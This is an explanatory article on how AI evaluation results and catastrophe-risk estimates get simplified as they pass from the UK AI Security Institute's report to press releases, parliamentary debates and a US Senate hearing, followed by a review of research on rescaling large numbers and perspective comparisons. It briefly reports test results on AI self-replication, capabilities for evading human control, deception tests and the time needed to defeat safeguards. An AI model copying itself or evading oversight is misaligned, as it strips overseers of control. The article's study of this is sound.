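# Presenting AI risk and evaluation figures to policymakers in familiar units

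## AI figures and how they reach legislators

Companies, universities and government bodies test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what the systems can do and what harm they might cause. These tests are called evaluations, and their results are nearly always numbers, such as a share of tasks completed, a length of time or a ratio between two groups of people. Experts also publish their own estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Legislators see both kinds of figures in briefings, hearings and news reports, and must rely partly on them to decide whether to regulate, spend money or wait. Few legislators can judge without help whether a 50% success rate on a cyber test is alarming.

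People who present AI figures to legislators often restate them in a familiar unit, meaning a unit or reference the audience knows from experience, such as an hour of work or the size of Texas. "Software tasks that would take a person an hour" is easier to picture than a score on a test with an obscure name. The restatement usually omits part of the original estimate, and each later summary omits more.

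### Five kinds of figure

Most of the examples here come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI is a government body that has tested leading AI models since November 2023, and the report was its first public account of the trends it had seen.

The simplest kind of figure is a success rate on test tasks. In late 2023 the best models succeeded in under 9% of attempts at "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, which are near the bottom of AISI's difficulty scale. Two years later the figure was 50%. A success rate counts the attempts that met the test's marking rule, and AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. It doesn't measure how closely the tasks resemble real-world conditions. AISI also tested models in a cyber range, a mock network where an attacker has to string many actions together, and success rates were still low at the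 second and third of nine stages. The rate also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools. Two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model.

A human-time measure states a task's difficulty as the time a person would need to do it. AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without human direction rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. These lengths are experts' estimates of how long another human expert would need. The measure is usually called the time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%, which is the rate AISI used. A system with a one-hour horizon at that rate fails about half the time at hour-long tasks, which the phrase "can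 complete hour-long tasks" does not convey. The measure also leaves out how long the AI system took and what it cost to run. AISI's "years of experience" measure is similar, but it describes the person who could do the task rather than the time the task would take.

A doubling time summarises how fast such a measure has grown over several years. AISI's was roughly eight months for the length of cyber tasks, which multiplies the length by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. AISI called the eight months "an estimated upper bound", meaning that the length doubles in eight months or less. A doubling time leaves out the starting level (going from ten seconds to twenty matters less than going from ten hours to twenty) and cannot show whether the trend will hold.

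According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, staff estimated in February 2026 that this capability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. An earlier estimate had put the doubling time at eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then ran well ahead of both trends. The 4.7-month estimate was based on an 80% success rate rather than 50%, with a cap on how much text the model could process, according to a passage reprinted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The eight-month estimate had been the same at both success rates.

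An uplift ratio is the success rate of people with AI help divided by the success rate of people without it. AISI asked people with no scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet. The confidence interval, a range that shows how imprecise an estimate is, ran from 2.8 to 7.9.

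This figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, and the two ratios can differ widely. The odds of success are the success rate p divided by the failure rate, p/(1 − p). Suppose 20% of the internet group had succeeded. Their odds would be 0.25, the AI group's odds would be about 1.18, and the AI group's success rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 20%, or four times as high. AISI's sentence gives neither group's rate, so readers can't use it to calculate the absolute difference between the rates, which is 34 percentage points in the first hypothetical case and 15 in the second. The figure also concerns written protocols, most of which nobody tried in a laboratory.

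The last kind of figure is an expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In a UK House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the committee that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity "at between 10% and 25%" (Hansard, 2026). Such a number expresses how strongly one person believes something and is not based on a count of events. Lord Fairfax did not give a date by which the catastrophe would happen, explain what would qualify as one, or say whether the estimate assumed that governments would act.

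### Four things a study can measure

Suppose a member of parliament reads that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months. A researcher who asks whether that sentence worked could mean any of four things, and people who write about presenting numbers often confuse them.

Understanding is whether a legislator knows what the number means and can use it. For example, if she is told that a system's one-hour horizon doubles every eight months, she can work out that it will reach four hours in sixteen months if the trend holds, and she knows that the system will still fail half the time at tasks of that length. Magnitude sensitivity is how much a person's judgement changes when the number changes. To measure it, a researcher compares answers to at least two versions of the sentence, such as one with eight months and one with four. If readers of both versions are equally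 worried, the change in the number did not affect their worry. Perceived size is how large or serious a person judges the stated quantity to be, and one version of the sentence is enough to measure it. Trust is whether the legislator believes the figure and the people who supplied it.

How large a figure feels, how sensitive readers are to its magnitude, how well they understand it and how much they trust it can change separately. A vivid comparison could make every figure feel bigger without helping readers tell four months from eight. An official who learns what the 50% in a time horizon means understands the figure better, but might well trust it less. An experiment that shows an effect on one of these outcomes therefore doesn't show an effect on the other three. Magnitude sensitivity arguably matters most for legislators, because a decision that would have been the same at any value of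 the figure wasn't based on the figure.

### From the report to the press release

The figures in the Trends Report began to lose their conditions in the report's own executive summary. The chapter on loss of control explains that the best model of early 2023 scored less than 5% on 11 of AISI's 20 tests of self-replication (an AI system copying itself onto other computers), and that two models had scored over 60% by summer 2025. The executive summary calls this a rise "from 5% to 60%" and doesn't mention that it covers only 11 of the tests. The summary also changes the meaning of the doubling time. In the body of the report, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles, but the summary says near the top that "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". These claims differ because a model can complete tasks twice as long without doubling its score on any test.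 The summary gives the precise version a few sentences later.

On 18 December 2025 the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's first report in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which promised "hard numbers" in place of speculation and included several of them.

| Figure | AI Security Institute, report | UK government, press release | Lost on the way |
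|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9%, later 50% "on average" | under 9%, later "around 50 per cent" | that 50% is an average |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | typically "over 10 years of experience" | "up to 10 years of experience" | "typically", and the direction of the limit |
| Hour-long software tasks | under 5%, later over 40% | the same | that the tasks were "well-scoped" ones from AISI's own set |
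| Length of cyber tasks | doubles roughly every eight months, at 50% success; an upper bound | "some cyber tasks", "roughly doubling every eight months" | the success rate and the upper bound |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards | 10 minutes for one model, over 7 hours for another; biological misuse only | "minutes to several hours", "roughly 40-fold" | that two models were compared, on one kind of misuse |
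| Protocols by non-experts | 4.7 times the odds, interval 2.8 to 7.9 | no figure | the ratio and the interval |
| Self-replication tests | under 5%, later over 60%, on 11 simplified tests | no figure; "only in controlled experiments" | the rates |

The oddest change is in the second row. AISI wrote in one place that expert-level tasks typically need "over 10 years" of experience, and in another "10+ years", so ten years is the minimum. The press release says the same tasks need "up to 10 years", which makes ten years the maximum and would include a task that someone could manage after three. A drafting slip seems the most likely explanation, since the change makes the achievement look smaller. The technology news site DIGIT repeated "up to 10 years". AISI's short version, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, keeps ten years as the minimum, describing tasks for "experts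 with over ten years of experience", but in the same paragraph it changes "under 9%" to 9%.

Neither wording includes the model's success rate, which may be what a legislator most wants to know. AISI claimed that a model in 2025 was the first to complete *any* expert-level tasks. A reader who remembers the years of experience and doesn't notice the missing success rate can easily conclude that AI now works at the level of a ten-year veteran.

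The safeguards row lost more detail in the press release than it may seem to have. AISI compared two particular models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. It added that progress had been much more limited for some systems and for other kinds of misuse. In the press release, the drafters wrote that the time rose "between model generations", which suggests that the whole field had improved, though they had just noted that protection "still varies across companies".

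General warnings were passed on rather better than specific ones. AISI had asked readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and the government repeated this near the end of its press release, saying that the findings are "not a prediction about the future", come from controlled tests, and do not assess the real-world risks of AI today. This warning applies equally to every figure, so it does not help readers judge any particular one. To know how far to trust the eight-month figure, they need the 50% and the upper bound.

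Officials also published a question-and-answer page that day, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It calls the report "evidence-based" and explains how ministers will use it, but includes none of the report's capability figures.

### From the briefing to the chamber

Members of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK parliament, get briefings from the House of Lords Library before many debates. For the debate of 8 January 2026, on whether advanced AI can stay "safe and controllable", the Library wrote a paper that takes fifteen minutes to read. The paper quotes the Trends Report's statement that "some of the capabilities" AI would need to evade human control "are improving", but omits the rise from 5% to 60%, which appears directly below that statement in AISI's summary.

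The omission leaves members unable to tell how large the improvement was, because "improving" could describe a rise from 5% to 7% as well as one from 5% to 60%. There is still some case for leaving the figure out, since a bare 60% in a short briefing might have misled more members than it informed. The self-replication tests are simplified versions of real actions, and AISI itself warned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the wild.

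No speaker in the debate used a result from AISI's tests, but several cited other figures. Besides Lord Fairfax's 10% to 25%, Hansard records Lord Goldsmith quoting the head of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, and Lord Clement-Jones reporting that 46% of senior managers in engineering do not understand AI. The choice of figures may partly reflect who supplied the material. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at every cognitive task), for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned helpful briefings from its advisers. Viscount Camrose thanked the Library for a definition.

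Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had also had support from ControlAI, read out AISI's sentence about a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He left out AISI's next remarks, which call the possibility uncertain, and cited none of its measurements. Lord Strasburger said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and that reviews of expert opinion suggested 5% to 20%. He compared these figures with risks in more familiar industries, arguing that even a 1% risk "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". Lord Markham, who opposed a one-sided moratorium, spoke of "risks of 10% or so" and called that pretty significant.

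Speakers in both debates cited probabilities of catastrophe, which nobody can measure, but not AISI's own test results. The subject partly explains this, since a success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks has little bearing on human extinction. But the peers also didn't mention the self-replication tests, which AISI built to track the very danger they were discussing. The four-minute speeches may also have contributed, since they left little time to explain what was tested, and "a 10% chance of extinction" seems to listeners to need no such explanation.

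One figure from the report appears to have reached the House of Lords, though it measures the institute's workload rather than AI itself. AISI wrote that it had studied "more than 30 frontier systems" over two years. On 8 January the minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that the institute had now tested more than 30 frontier models. On 3 February he said that it had carried out "more than 30 such tests" in "the last couple of months", referring to tests for autonomous self-replication and deception (Hansard, 2026). AISI may have run that many tests in two months, but the minister was more probably repeating the earlier figure with the wrong time period.

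Ministers also restated the findings of the AI Security Institute (AISI) in words. On 26 January, according to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain". "Almost certain" is a verbal probability, a phrase used in place of a number. AISI had been much more careful in the short version of its Trends Report, where it wrote that the trends "are not guaranteed to continue", though people must take seriously the possibility that they will. Baroness Lloyd did not name a document, and AISI may have used the words she quoted elsewhere.

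A figure can change even from one speaker to the next. On 3 February Lord Leong said that "some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger, who spoke next, took him to have said that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" within "the next couple of years". She had left out "some experts", replaced "could" with "is expected", and shortened about four years to two. A few minutes later, in the same Hansard record, Lord Ranger said that most experts predict artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and nobody tried to reconcile the two dates.

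The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a House of Commons hearing on 8 July at which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave no number when asked about the gravest risk. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, read out a warning of "potentially even existential harms" from a government paper on scenarios for 2030. Narayan replied that this was "a pretty low-probability scenario" which he took very seriously because the impact would be so high. One listener could take "pretty low" to mean one in ten and another one in ten thousand, and the case for spending money on the problem would be weaker at the lower probability.

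### A witness before the US Senate

The path of one report through one parliament shows what can happen to AI figures but not how often it happens, even with a second case from another country. The American case is useful because the witness was careful.

On 11 June 2026 the Senate's banking committee held a hearing on AI and the American economy. Rinehart (2026), a senior fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, submitted a long review of the research, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. One study it described was a randomised trial by Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, who let experienced programmers use AI tools on some tasks and not on others. AI increased the time the programmers took by 19%. The programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%, and experts in economics and in machine learning had predicted cuts of 38% and 39%.

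This figure is closer to an uplift ratio than to a test score, since it compares people with AI to people without it, and here the uplift was negative. Rinehart kept the qualifications that matter most. He told the senators that the trial was "much more limited" than others he had described, with "just 16" developers and 246 tasks, and that the developers were experienced. He gave no confidence interval, which is an important omission for a sample of 16 people. The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, which were more than a year old by the time of the hearing, but that date appears only in a footnote, as part of the paper's title. In the main text, he uses the result to support a present-tense claim that AI "has real limits".

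Rinehart's review contains a second 19%, two pages earlier. On a difficult management task, people who used AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than people who did not. One figure measures time and the other measures correctness, and they come from different trials, with different participants and tasks. A senator who left the hearing remembering that "AI makes skilled people 19% worse" would have no way of telling which figure that came from.

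## Converting large numbers into smaller ones

Some figures are hard for legislators to judge simply because they are large. In 2021 President Joe Biden told an interviewer that a programme for Central America cost "almost $800 billion", when the true sum was $750 million. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, cite this slip as an example of a common confusion and test rescaling as a remedy. Rescaling means dividing a number by a constant, such as the population, and giving the smaller result. For example, a $3 billion programme in a country of 300 million people costs $10 a person.

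Most AI test results are already small numbers, such as 50% or eight months, so rescaling them helps little. Rescaling is more useful for the amounts that companies spend on building AI and governments spend on checking it.

### Why large numbers are hard to tell apart

People can judge which of two groups is larger without counting, and how well they do depends on the ratio between the groups. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Numerical Cognition* gives the example that most people who see 50 apples flashed on a screen, then 30, can tell which group was larger. Psychologists often describe this ability with a mental number line on which each number is placed at its logarithm. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* explains that each number covers a blurred region of this line, and neighbouring regions overlap.

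On a logarithmic number line, the distance between two numbers a and b is log b − log a, or log(b/a). In natural logarithms, $2 and $4 are 0.69 apart, while $1,002 and $1,004 are only 0.002 apart, so the first pair feels further apart even though both pairs differ by $2.

The logarithmic account does not explain why $2 billion and $4 billion should be harder to tell apart than $2 and $4. Both pairs have a ratio of two, so both are 0.69 apart on the logarithmic line. Rescaling divides every number by the same constant and leaves the ratios unchanged, so it would have no effect if the line were exactly logarithmic with equal blur everywhere. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues use the logarithmic account to motivate rescaling, but they accept that their results don't fit it.

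Rescaling can help people tell large numbers apart only if the spread of their estimates grows faster than the numbers do. Suppose that people's estimates of a number n centre on n, with a spread (standard deviation) proportional to n^g. Multiplying two numbers by k multiplies the distance between them by k and the spread by k^g, so people's ability to tell them apart changes by a factor of k^(1 − g). If g is 1, nothing changes. If g is 1.02, an invented value, and k is 300 million, the factor is about 0.68, so even a g slightly above 1 would reduce that ability by about a third. The noisier-than-logarithmic account holds that g is greater than 1, and Boyce-Jacino and colleagues think their data favour it.

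The precision of people's estimates can depend more on the range of numbers they expect than on the size of the number itself. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) asked 36 people to estimate how many dots had appeared on a screen. When there were 60 dots, the spread of the answers was 4.2 if the possible numbers ran from 50 to 70, and 8.4 if they ran from 30 to 90. The range tripled, but the spread only doubled. If people judged budgets the same way, larger sums would, if anything, be easier to tell apart relative to their size, but a result about a few dozen dots may not apply to budgets.

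The difficulty may also lie in the words. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place numbers on a line. About half placed them in proportion. Nearly all the others put 1 million roughly halfway between 1 thousand and 1 billion, though it belongs a thousandth of the way along, and spaced the numbers evenly within each half. They seemed to treat "thousand", "million" and "billion" as equal steps. People who do this compare 2 million with 800 million well, but according to the science magazine Nautilus, many of them treat 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same, and writing out the zeros doesn't help. They would think the US National Science Foundation's $7.463 billion for 2016 was a sizeable share of the $3.54 trillion federal total, when it was 0.2%.

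*Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* reports jumps in estimates near the boundaries between words such as "million" and "billion" in most or all participants, including the accurate ones. On this account, people can easily compare $2 billion and $4 billion because both are in billions, but they have trouble when one sum is in millions and the other in billions.

Studies conflict on whether size alone makes numbers harder to place accurately on a line. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students were off by an average of 11.73 mm at the million scale and 22.87 mm at the billion scale. *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* reports equal accuracy for thousands and millions, on lines that went no higher than 100 million. One explanation it offers is that participants mentally crossed out the zeros, which would mean they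 rescaled the numbers themselves.

### Experiments on government spending

In the simplest test, from *Too Big to Comprehend* (Saiewitz and Piercey, 2019), participants read a proposal for federal spending on things such as job training and infrastructure. The proposal cost $718 million for half of them and $718 billion for the other half. Some saw the total and others saw the cost per household, which was $5.74 or $5,744.

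One version cost a thousand times as much as the other, so the experiment directly measured how sensitive people were to the size of a cost. People who saw the totals supported both versions equally, while people who saw the household figures gave the more expensive version significantly less support. Accounting professors Saiewitz and Piercey write in The Conversation that when they then showed the household figures to the people who had seen only totals, support for the more expensive version fell by a similar amount. Both liberals and conservatives became more sensitive to cost.

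Boyce-Jacino and colleagues followed with four experiments on American users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The first, in spring 2020, had 392 participants and used a much smaller ratio of 20 to 1. Each participant read about one of four Covid-19 relief measures: a national package of $100 billion or $2 trillion, or a payment of $1,200 or $24,000 per person. They then rated from 0 to 100 how well it would address the economic damage. The larger payment scored about 36 points higher than the smaller one, but the larger package scored only about 10 points higher.

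Since the ratio was the same, a logarithmic line would have given equal gaps. Gretchen Chapman, one of the researchers, said in a Carnegie Mellon University news item that the result suggests a representation "more curved than a log function", though similar to one. The inference is rather weak. As the researchers note, the two pairs don't describe equivalent amounts, since $2 trillion shared among 300 million people is about $6,700 each, far less than $24,000. People also know from rent and wages what $24,000 would do for a household, and that knowledge could have widened the gap regardless of the size of the numbers.

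The next experiment avoided this problem by stating the same costs in two ways. The 401 participants learned the names of eight government programmes and then saw each programme's cost for three seconds, either as a national total or per person. They then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect order, which 34 people earned. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, and someone guessing would order 14 of them correctly on average. Participants who saw national totals averaged 17.90 correct pairs, and those who saw costs per person averaged 19.22.

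That is a gain of 1.3 pairs out of 28, with a p-value of 0.021, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. The gain is still small compared with the differences between individuals, whose scores had a standard deviation of five to six pairs in each group. Even with the smaller numbers, people got nearly a third of the pairs wrong. People who did better on a test of mathematical skill also ranked the programmes better.

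In the last experiment, 399 people each made eight choices between two programmes to fund, one costing millions and the other billions. In four pairs, the programmes had the same purpose and the same grade for effectiveness, so price was the only good reason to prefer one. The other four pairs differed in purpose and grade, so someone could sensibly pay more for the better programme. Across all eight pairs, participants chose the cheaper programme 62.9% of the time when they saw national totals and 69.4% of the time when they saw costs per person. That is about one more choice of the cheaper programme for every two people.

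### Capitol domes

Costs per person are smaller numbers than national totals, use a more familiar scale and sound more personal. Any of these differences could have improved the ranking. To separate them, Boyce-Jacino and colleagues repeated the ranking task with 399 people and a unit that nobody uses. They estimated that the materials for the dome of the US Capitol cost $20 million, called this sum one "capitol dome", and restated the programmes' costs in domes, ranging from 1 to 750.

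The unfamiliar unit also helped. People who saw costs in domes ordered 19.9 pairs correctly, compared with 18.3 for those who saw dollar totals (p = 0.006). This gain was at least as large as the gain from showing costs per person, though it came from a separate experiment. People don't have a sense of what a dome costs or expect to pay for one, so in this task smaller numbers were enough to help without a familiar or personally relevant unit.

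Older research on the euro seems to contradict this. *Money counts* (Grimalda, Ottoboni and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Dehaene and Marques in which European students estimated prices shortly before the euro arrived. The students were less precise in euros than in the currency they used every day. Later work found that people's estimates in euros improved, depending on how often they bought the item.

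The difference probably lies in the task. Estimating the price of a loaf in euros requires knowing what a euro is worth, while ranking 30 domes below 400 domes only requires knowing that 30 is less than 400. An unfamiliar unit can therefore help a legislator compare several sums, but not judge whether any of them is large. For that she needs a unit whose worth she knows, or a comparison with something familiar, such as the area of Texas.

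The dome experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that people were confused by the change from "million" to "billion" rather than by the size of the numbers, because the national totals used both words and the dome figures used neither. The other experiments have the same limitation, since $100 billion and $2 trillion use different words, as do Saiewitz and Piercey's two totals and every pair in the funding experiment. A researcher could test this explanation by giving one group "$600 million" and "$3 billion" and another group "$600 million" and "$3,000 million".

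If the confusion comes from the words "million" and "billion", a table with "$ million" at the top of the column might work as well as costs per person, with less risk of misleading anyone. The table divides every sum by a million and needs no population figure or object for comparison. Practice may also help. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students who had done an exercise with feedback on their answers placed numbers at the billion scale more accurately than a control group from an earlier term. Their average error at that scale was about the same as students' average error at the million scale.

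The first Covid-19 experiment repeated Saiewitz and Piercey's main finding with a smaller ratio and a different outcome measure. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2022 experiments, successful or failed. Research of this kind is scarce. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of how presentation affects views on social policy, covers only three studies that compared equivalent information in different formats. None of the spending experiments used AI figures or recruited officials, though other researchers have directly tested officials' sensitivity to a programme's impact.

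### Dividing AI spending by a population

After the companies' first-quarter results in 2026, the technology site Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the year at about $725 billion. This is spending on lasting assets such as data centres. If a government's AI safety institute received $100 million a year, the companies' planned spending would be about 7,250 times its budget.

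Divided by 300 million, the round US population that Boyce-Jacino and colleagues used, the companies' spending comes to $2,417 a person and the institute's to 33 cents. The ratio is still 7,250 because both sums are divided by the same number. It would change if the sums were divided by different numbers or covered different periods, even if each division were correct.

| Division used | Companies | Institute | Apparent ratio |
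|---|---|---|---|
| None | $725 billion | $100 million | 7,250 |
| Both by 300 million people, for one year | $2,417 | $0.33 | 7,250 |
| Companies by the world's 8 billion people, institute by a country of 60 million | $91 | $1.67 | 54 |
| Both by 300 million, but four years of the institute's budget | $2,417 | $1.33 | about 1,800 |
| Both by 300 million, but companies per day and institute per year | $6.62 | $0.33 | 20 |

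The row with two populations shows the easiest mistake to make in good faith. The companies sell to the whole world and the institute serves one country, so each divisor looks reasonable by itself. The mistake in the four-year row can happen whenever a government announces several years of funding as a single sum and a speaker compares it with a company's annual figure. Rounding also distorts the comparison somewhat, since rounding 33 cents down to 30 raises the apparent ratio to about 8,000.

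Dividing two totals by different populations is sometimes the right choice. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* points out that the richest 10% of Americans hold about three times as much wealth as everyone else combined. Since the remaining 90% is nine times as large a group, the average person in the top tenth holds about 27 times as much as the average person outside it. Participants who read the version with averages were more willing to support redistribution. Both statements are true, but the first compares group totals and the second compares people. A legislator who wants to know whether the institute can keep up with the companies needs to compare totals, so both figures need the same divisor.

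### Small numbers and perceived size

Any national sum looks trivial when divided among enough people. In a country of 300 million, anything that costs less than $300 million comes to under a dollar per person. A minister can cite a cost of 33 cents per citizen to defend the institute's budget, and an opponent can cite the same figure to argue that nobody would notice if the institute closed.

Converting a large number into a smaller one can just as easily make a cost seem larger. The Conversation's article restates a $1.9 trillion relief bill as about $15,000 per household, which Saiewitz and Piercey expected would lower support for the bill. There are fewer households than people, so the per-household figure is larger than the per-person figure, by a factor of about 2.4 using their number of households and the 300 million people above. Saiewitz and Piercey also warn that readers may wrongly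 think they owe the amount themselves, although the experiment found that this misunderstanding did not explain readers' greater sensitivity to cost. The misunderstanding would be worse with the technology companies, because "$2,417 per American" sounds like a tax bill even though private firms are spending the money.

Changing only the form of a number can change how people judge it. In a survey experiment on foreign aid, reported in *We spend how much*, some American respondents read that their government spends $38 billion on aid, and others that it spends 1% of the budget. Of those who saw the dollar amount, 14.7% called it about right and 4.1% too little, compared with 29.2% and 12.3% of those who saw the percentage. Respondents who saw both fell in between. The experiment can't show which group judged the aid budget correctly, because there is no correct answer to whether spending is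 "about right".

The ranking experiments have a similar limit. Someone could rank all eight programmes correctly while believing that each costs a tenth of the true amount. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues acknowledge that ranking doesn't require people to remember how far apart the costs are, and they didn't measure whether people remembered this. They also suggest that smaller numbers might change how people see a programme's benefits, but they didn't measure that either.

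People seem to need fixed points to judge size well. Grimalda and colleagues had participants place banknotes from €5 to €500 on a line. Most people spaced the notes in proportion to their value when the ends of the line were labelled €2 and €503. When the labels were "little" and "much", most people's placements fitted a logarithmic curve better, with the larger notes squeezed together. A legislator who hears that the institute costs 33 cents a person is closer to the second situation. To judge whether the budget is enough, she would need to know what it costs to test one AI model and how many models the institute has to test in a year.

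## Comparing unfamiliar quantities with familiar things

Someone briefing a legislator can help her judge an unfamiliar number by adding a perspective sentence, a short sentence that restates the number as a ratio, a rank or a multiple of something she knows. Microsoft's *Perspectives Engine* page gives the example of "about the size of Texas" for Afghanistan's 251,827 square miles. The page describes a tool that adds such sentences to Bing search answers and suggests them to people writing in PowerPoint and Word, so an official drafting a briefing may be offered a comparison without looking for one.

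A ratio divides the number by a reference quantity. The Marketing Society's *The power of context* gives an example from early research, in which a storm left one million people homeless in Honduras, or "about 12% of the population". A rank gives the number's place in a list, such as the third-highest crime rate among American cities. A writer can also change the unit by applying a conversion rate. An example from Microsoft converts the 137 calories in a scoop of ice cream to about 11 minutes of running.

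All three operations lose information. A rank hides the distances between items, so the third-highest crime rate could be just below the highest or half of it. A change of unit is only as accurate as its conversion rate, which can vary. Running, for example, burns more calories in a heavier person. A ratio needs a reference figure from the right date. The storm in the example is presumably Hurricane Mitch, which struck in 1998, when Honduras had a little over six million people. One million was then about 16% of the population. The example's figure of 12% fits the larger population of some fifteen years later.

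### Recall, estimation and wrong numbers

Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, tested perspective sentences on numbers from online news articles. Online workers wrote the sentences for individual articles, using templates for the three operations. The researchers then ran three randomised online experiments with over 3,200 participants in all. These experiments used only a handful of the sentences, according to Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, which shares two authors with the 2016 paper.

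The sentences made participants better at recalling numbers they had read, estimating numbers they had not read, and spotting numbers the researchers had altered. Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies*, put the gains in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15% but give no figure for spotting altered numbers.

One of the test sentences shows how this might work. A news article reported that Americans own almost 300 million firearms, and the perspective sentence added that this is about one for every person in the United States. A reader who remembers that ratio and knows the population can work out the total later. If a newspaper printed 3 billion by mistake, the same reader could calculate that this means about ten guns per person, and doubt it. The sentence would do little for a reader who doesn't know the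 population. This explanation is also only plausible. Microsoft reports that the researchers were left asking whether the sentences help by repeating the number, by giving readers more to connect it to in memory, or in some other way.

Recall and estimation test understanding. Spotting an altered number comes closer to testing magnitude sensitivity, because the reader has to react to a change in the number. But a reader can notice that a budget figure is wrong and still support the same policy at either value. The outcomes did not include perceived size or trust.

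### Familiar references and simple multipliers

Any number can be compared with thousands of things. Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, ran randomised experiments with over 1,000 participants to find out which comparisons work best. They compared the areas and populations of countries with those of American states. They first measured how well people knew each state by asking them to estimate its size, then built a statistical model to choose the best comparison.

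Comparisons that used familiar states and simple multipliers worked best, even when another comparison was more accurate. Microsoft reports that Americans grasp Pakistan's area of 307,373 square miles more easily as twice the size of California than as five times the size of Georgia. Two Californias come to about 327,000 square miles, which is 7% too much, and five Georgias to about 297,000, which is 3% too little. The benefits to comprehension lasted at least six weeks, which matters if a legislator votes long after the briefing.

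Simple multipliers can hide changes in a figure. If a writer rounds to one significant figure, as Cao and colleagues did in their system, "about twice" covers every ratio from 1.5 to 2.5, so a company's spending could rise by two-thirds without any change in the sentence. This is a problem for AI trends, where the change is usually what is worth reporting, but not for fixed quantities such as the area of Pakistan.

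Hullman and colleagues extended the work to weights, heights, lengths and volumes. They tried listing objects of similar size (28 pounds is about the weight of a microwave), using an object as the unit (3 feet is about twice the height of a single bed) and matching one ratio with another (Mercury is to Earth as a sugar bowl is to a watering can). By their criteria for a good reference object, people should know both the object and the relevant measurement of it. The object should also be solid and countable, vary little in size, and be close in size to the thing described.

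A crayon is too short to be a useful comparison for 55 inches. The researchers illustrate this by describing 55 inches as "about the length of 46 crayons", which readers would have to work out by multiplying. The figure is also wrong, since an ordinary crayon is about three and a half inches long and 55 inches is closer to 15 of them. The error is easy to miss, and readers are unlikely to check a comparison they cannot picture.

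The team then built a database of 1,192 kinds of familiar objects and tested it with online readers. Readers rated articles with comparisons about 2 points more helpful on a 7-point scale, give or take half a point. Seeing objects of similar size made people 8% more accurate at estimating unfamiliar measurements, give or take 1.6 percentage points. The two results are on different scales, but the gain in perceived helpfulness was large and the gain in accuracy was modest, so a legislator's remark that a comparison was helpful is weak evidence that she understood the figure.

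Low variance is probably the hardest of these requirements for AI figures to meet. Microwaves are similar to one another, but the hours and years of human work used as references for AI capability vary greatly depending on who does the work.

### Comparisons chosen by software

Good comparisons take effort to write, so researchers have tried to automate them. In *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, Chaganty and Liang (2016) used a program to combine several facts into one description. It could restate $131 million as the cost of employing everyone in Texas over a lunch period. To make sense of this, a reader needs to know the population of Texas, a typical wage and the length of lunch. Cao and colleagues report that the program drew on fewer than 200 reference quantities, and that users most often complained that the comparison didn't suit the story.

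Cao's team compared three ways of producing sentences about dollar amounts. The simplest divided every sum by 325 million, the approximate US population. For the second, 118 online workers proposed 145 reference objects, and other workers rated and checked them. Only 34 were both well rated and accurate, meaning the typical price the checkers found was within 20% of the sum. The third searched 4,228 references, mostly from the open database Wikidata, for one that suited the surrounding text. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, the three methods gave about $0.30 per person, the cost of a private high-end jet, and 0.01% of the military budget.

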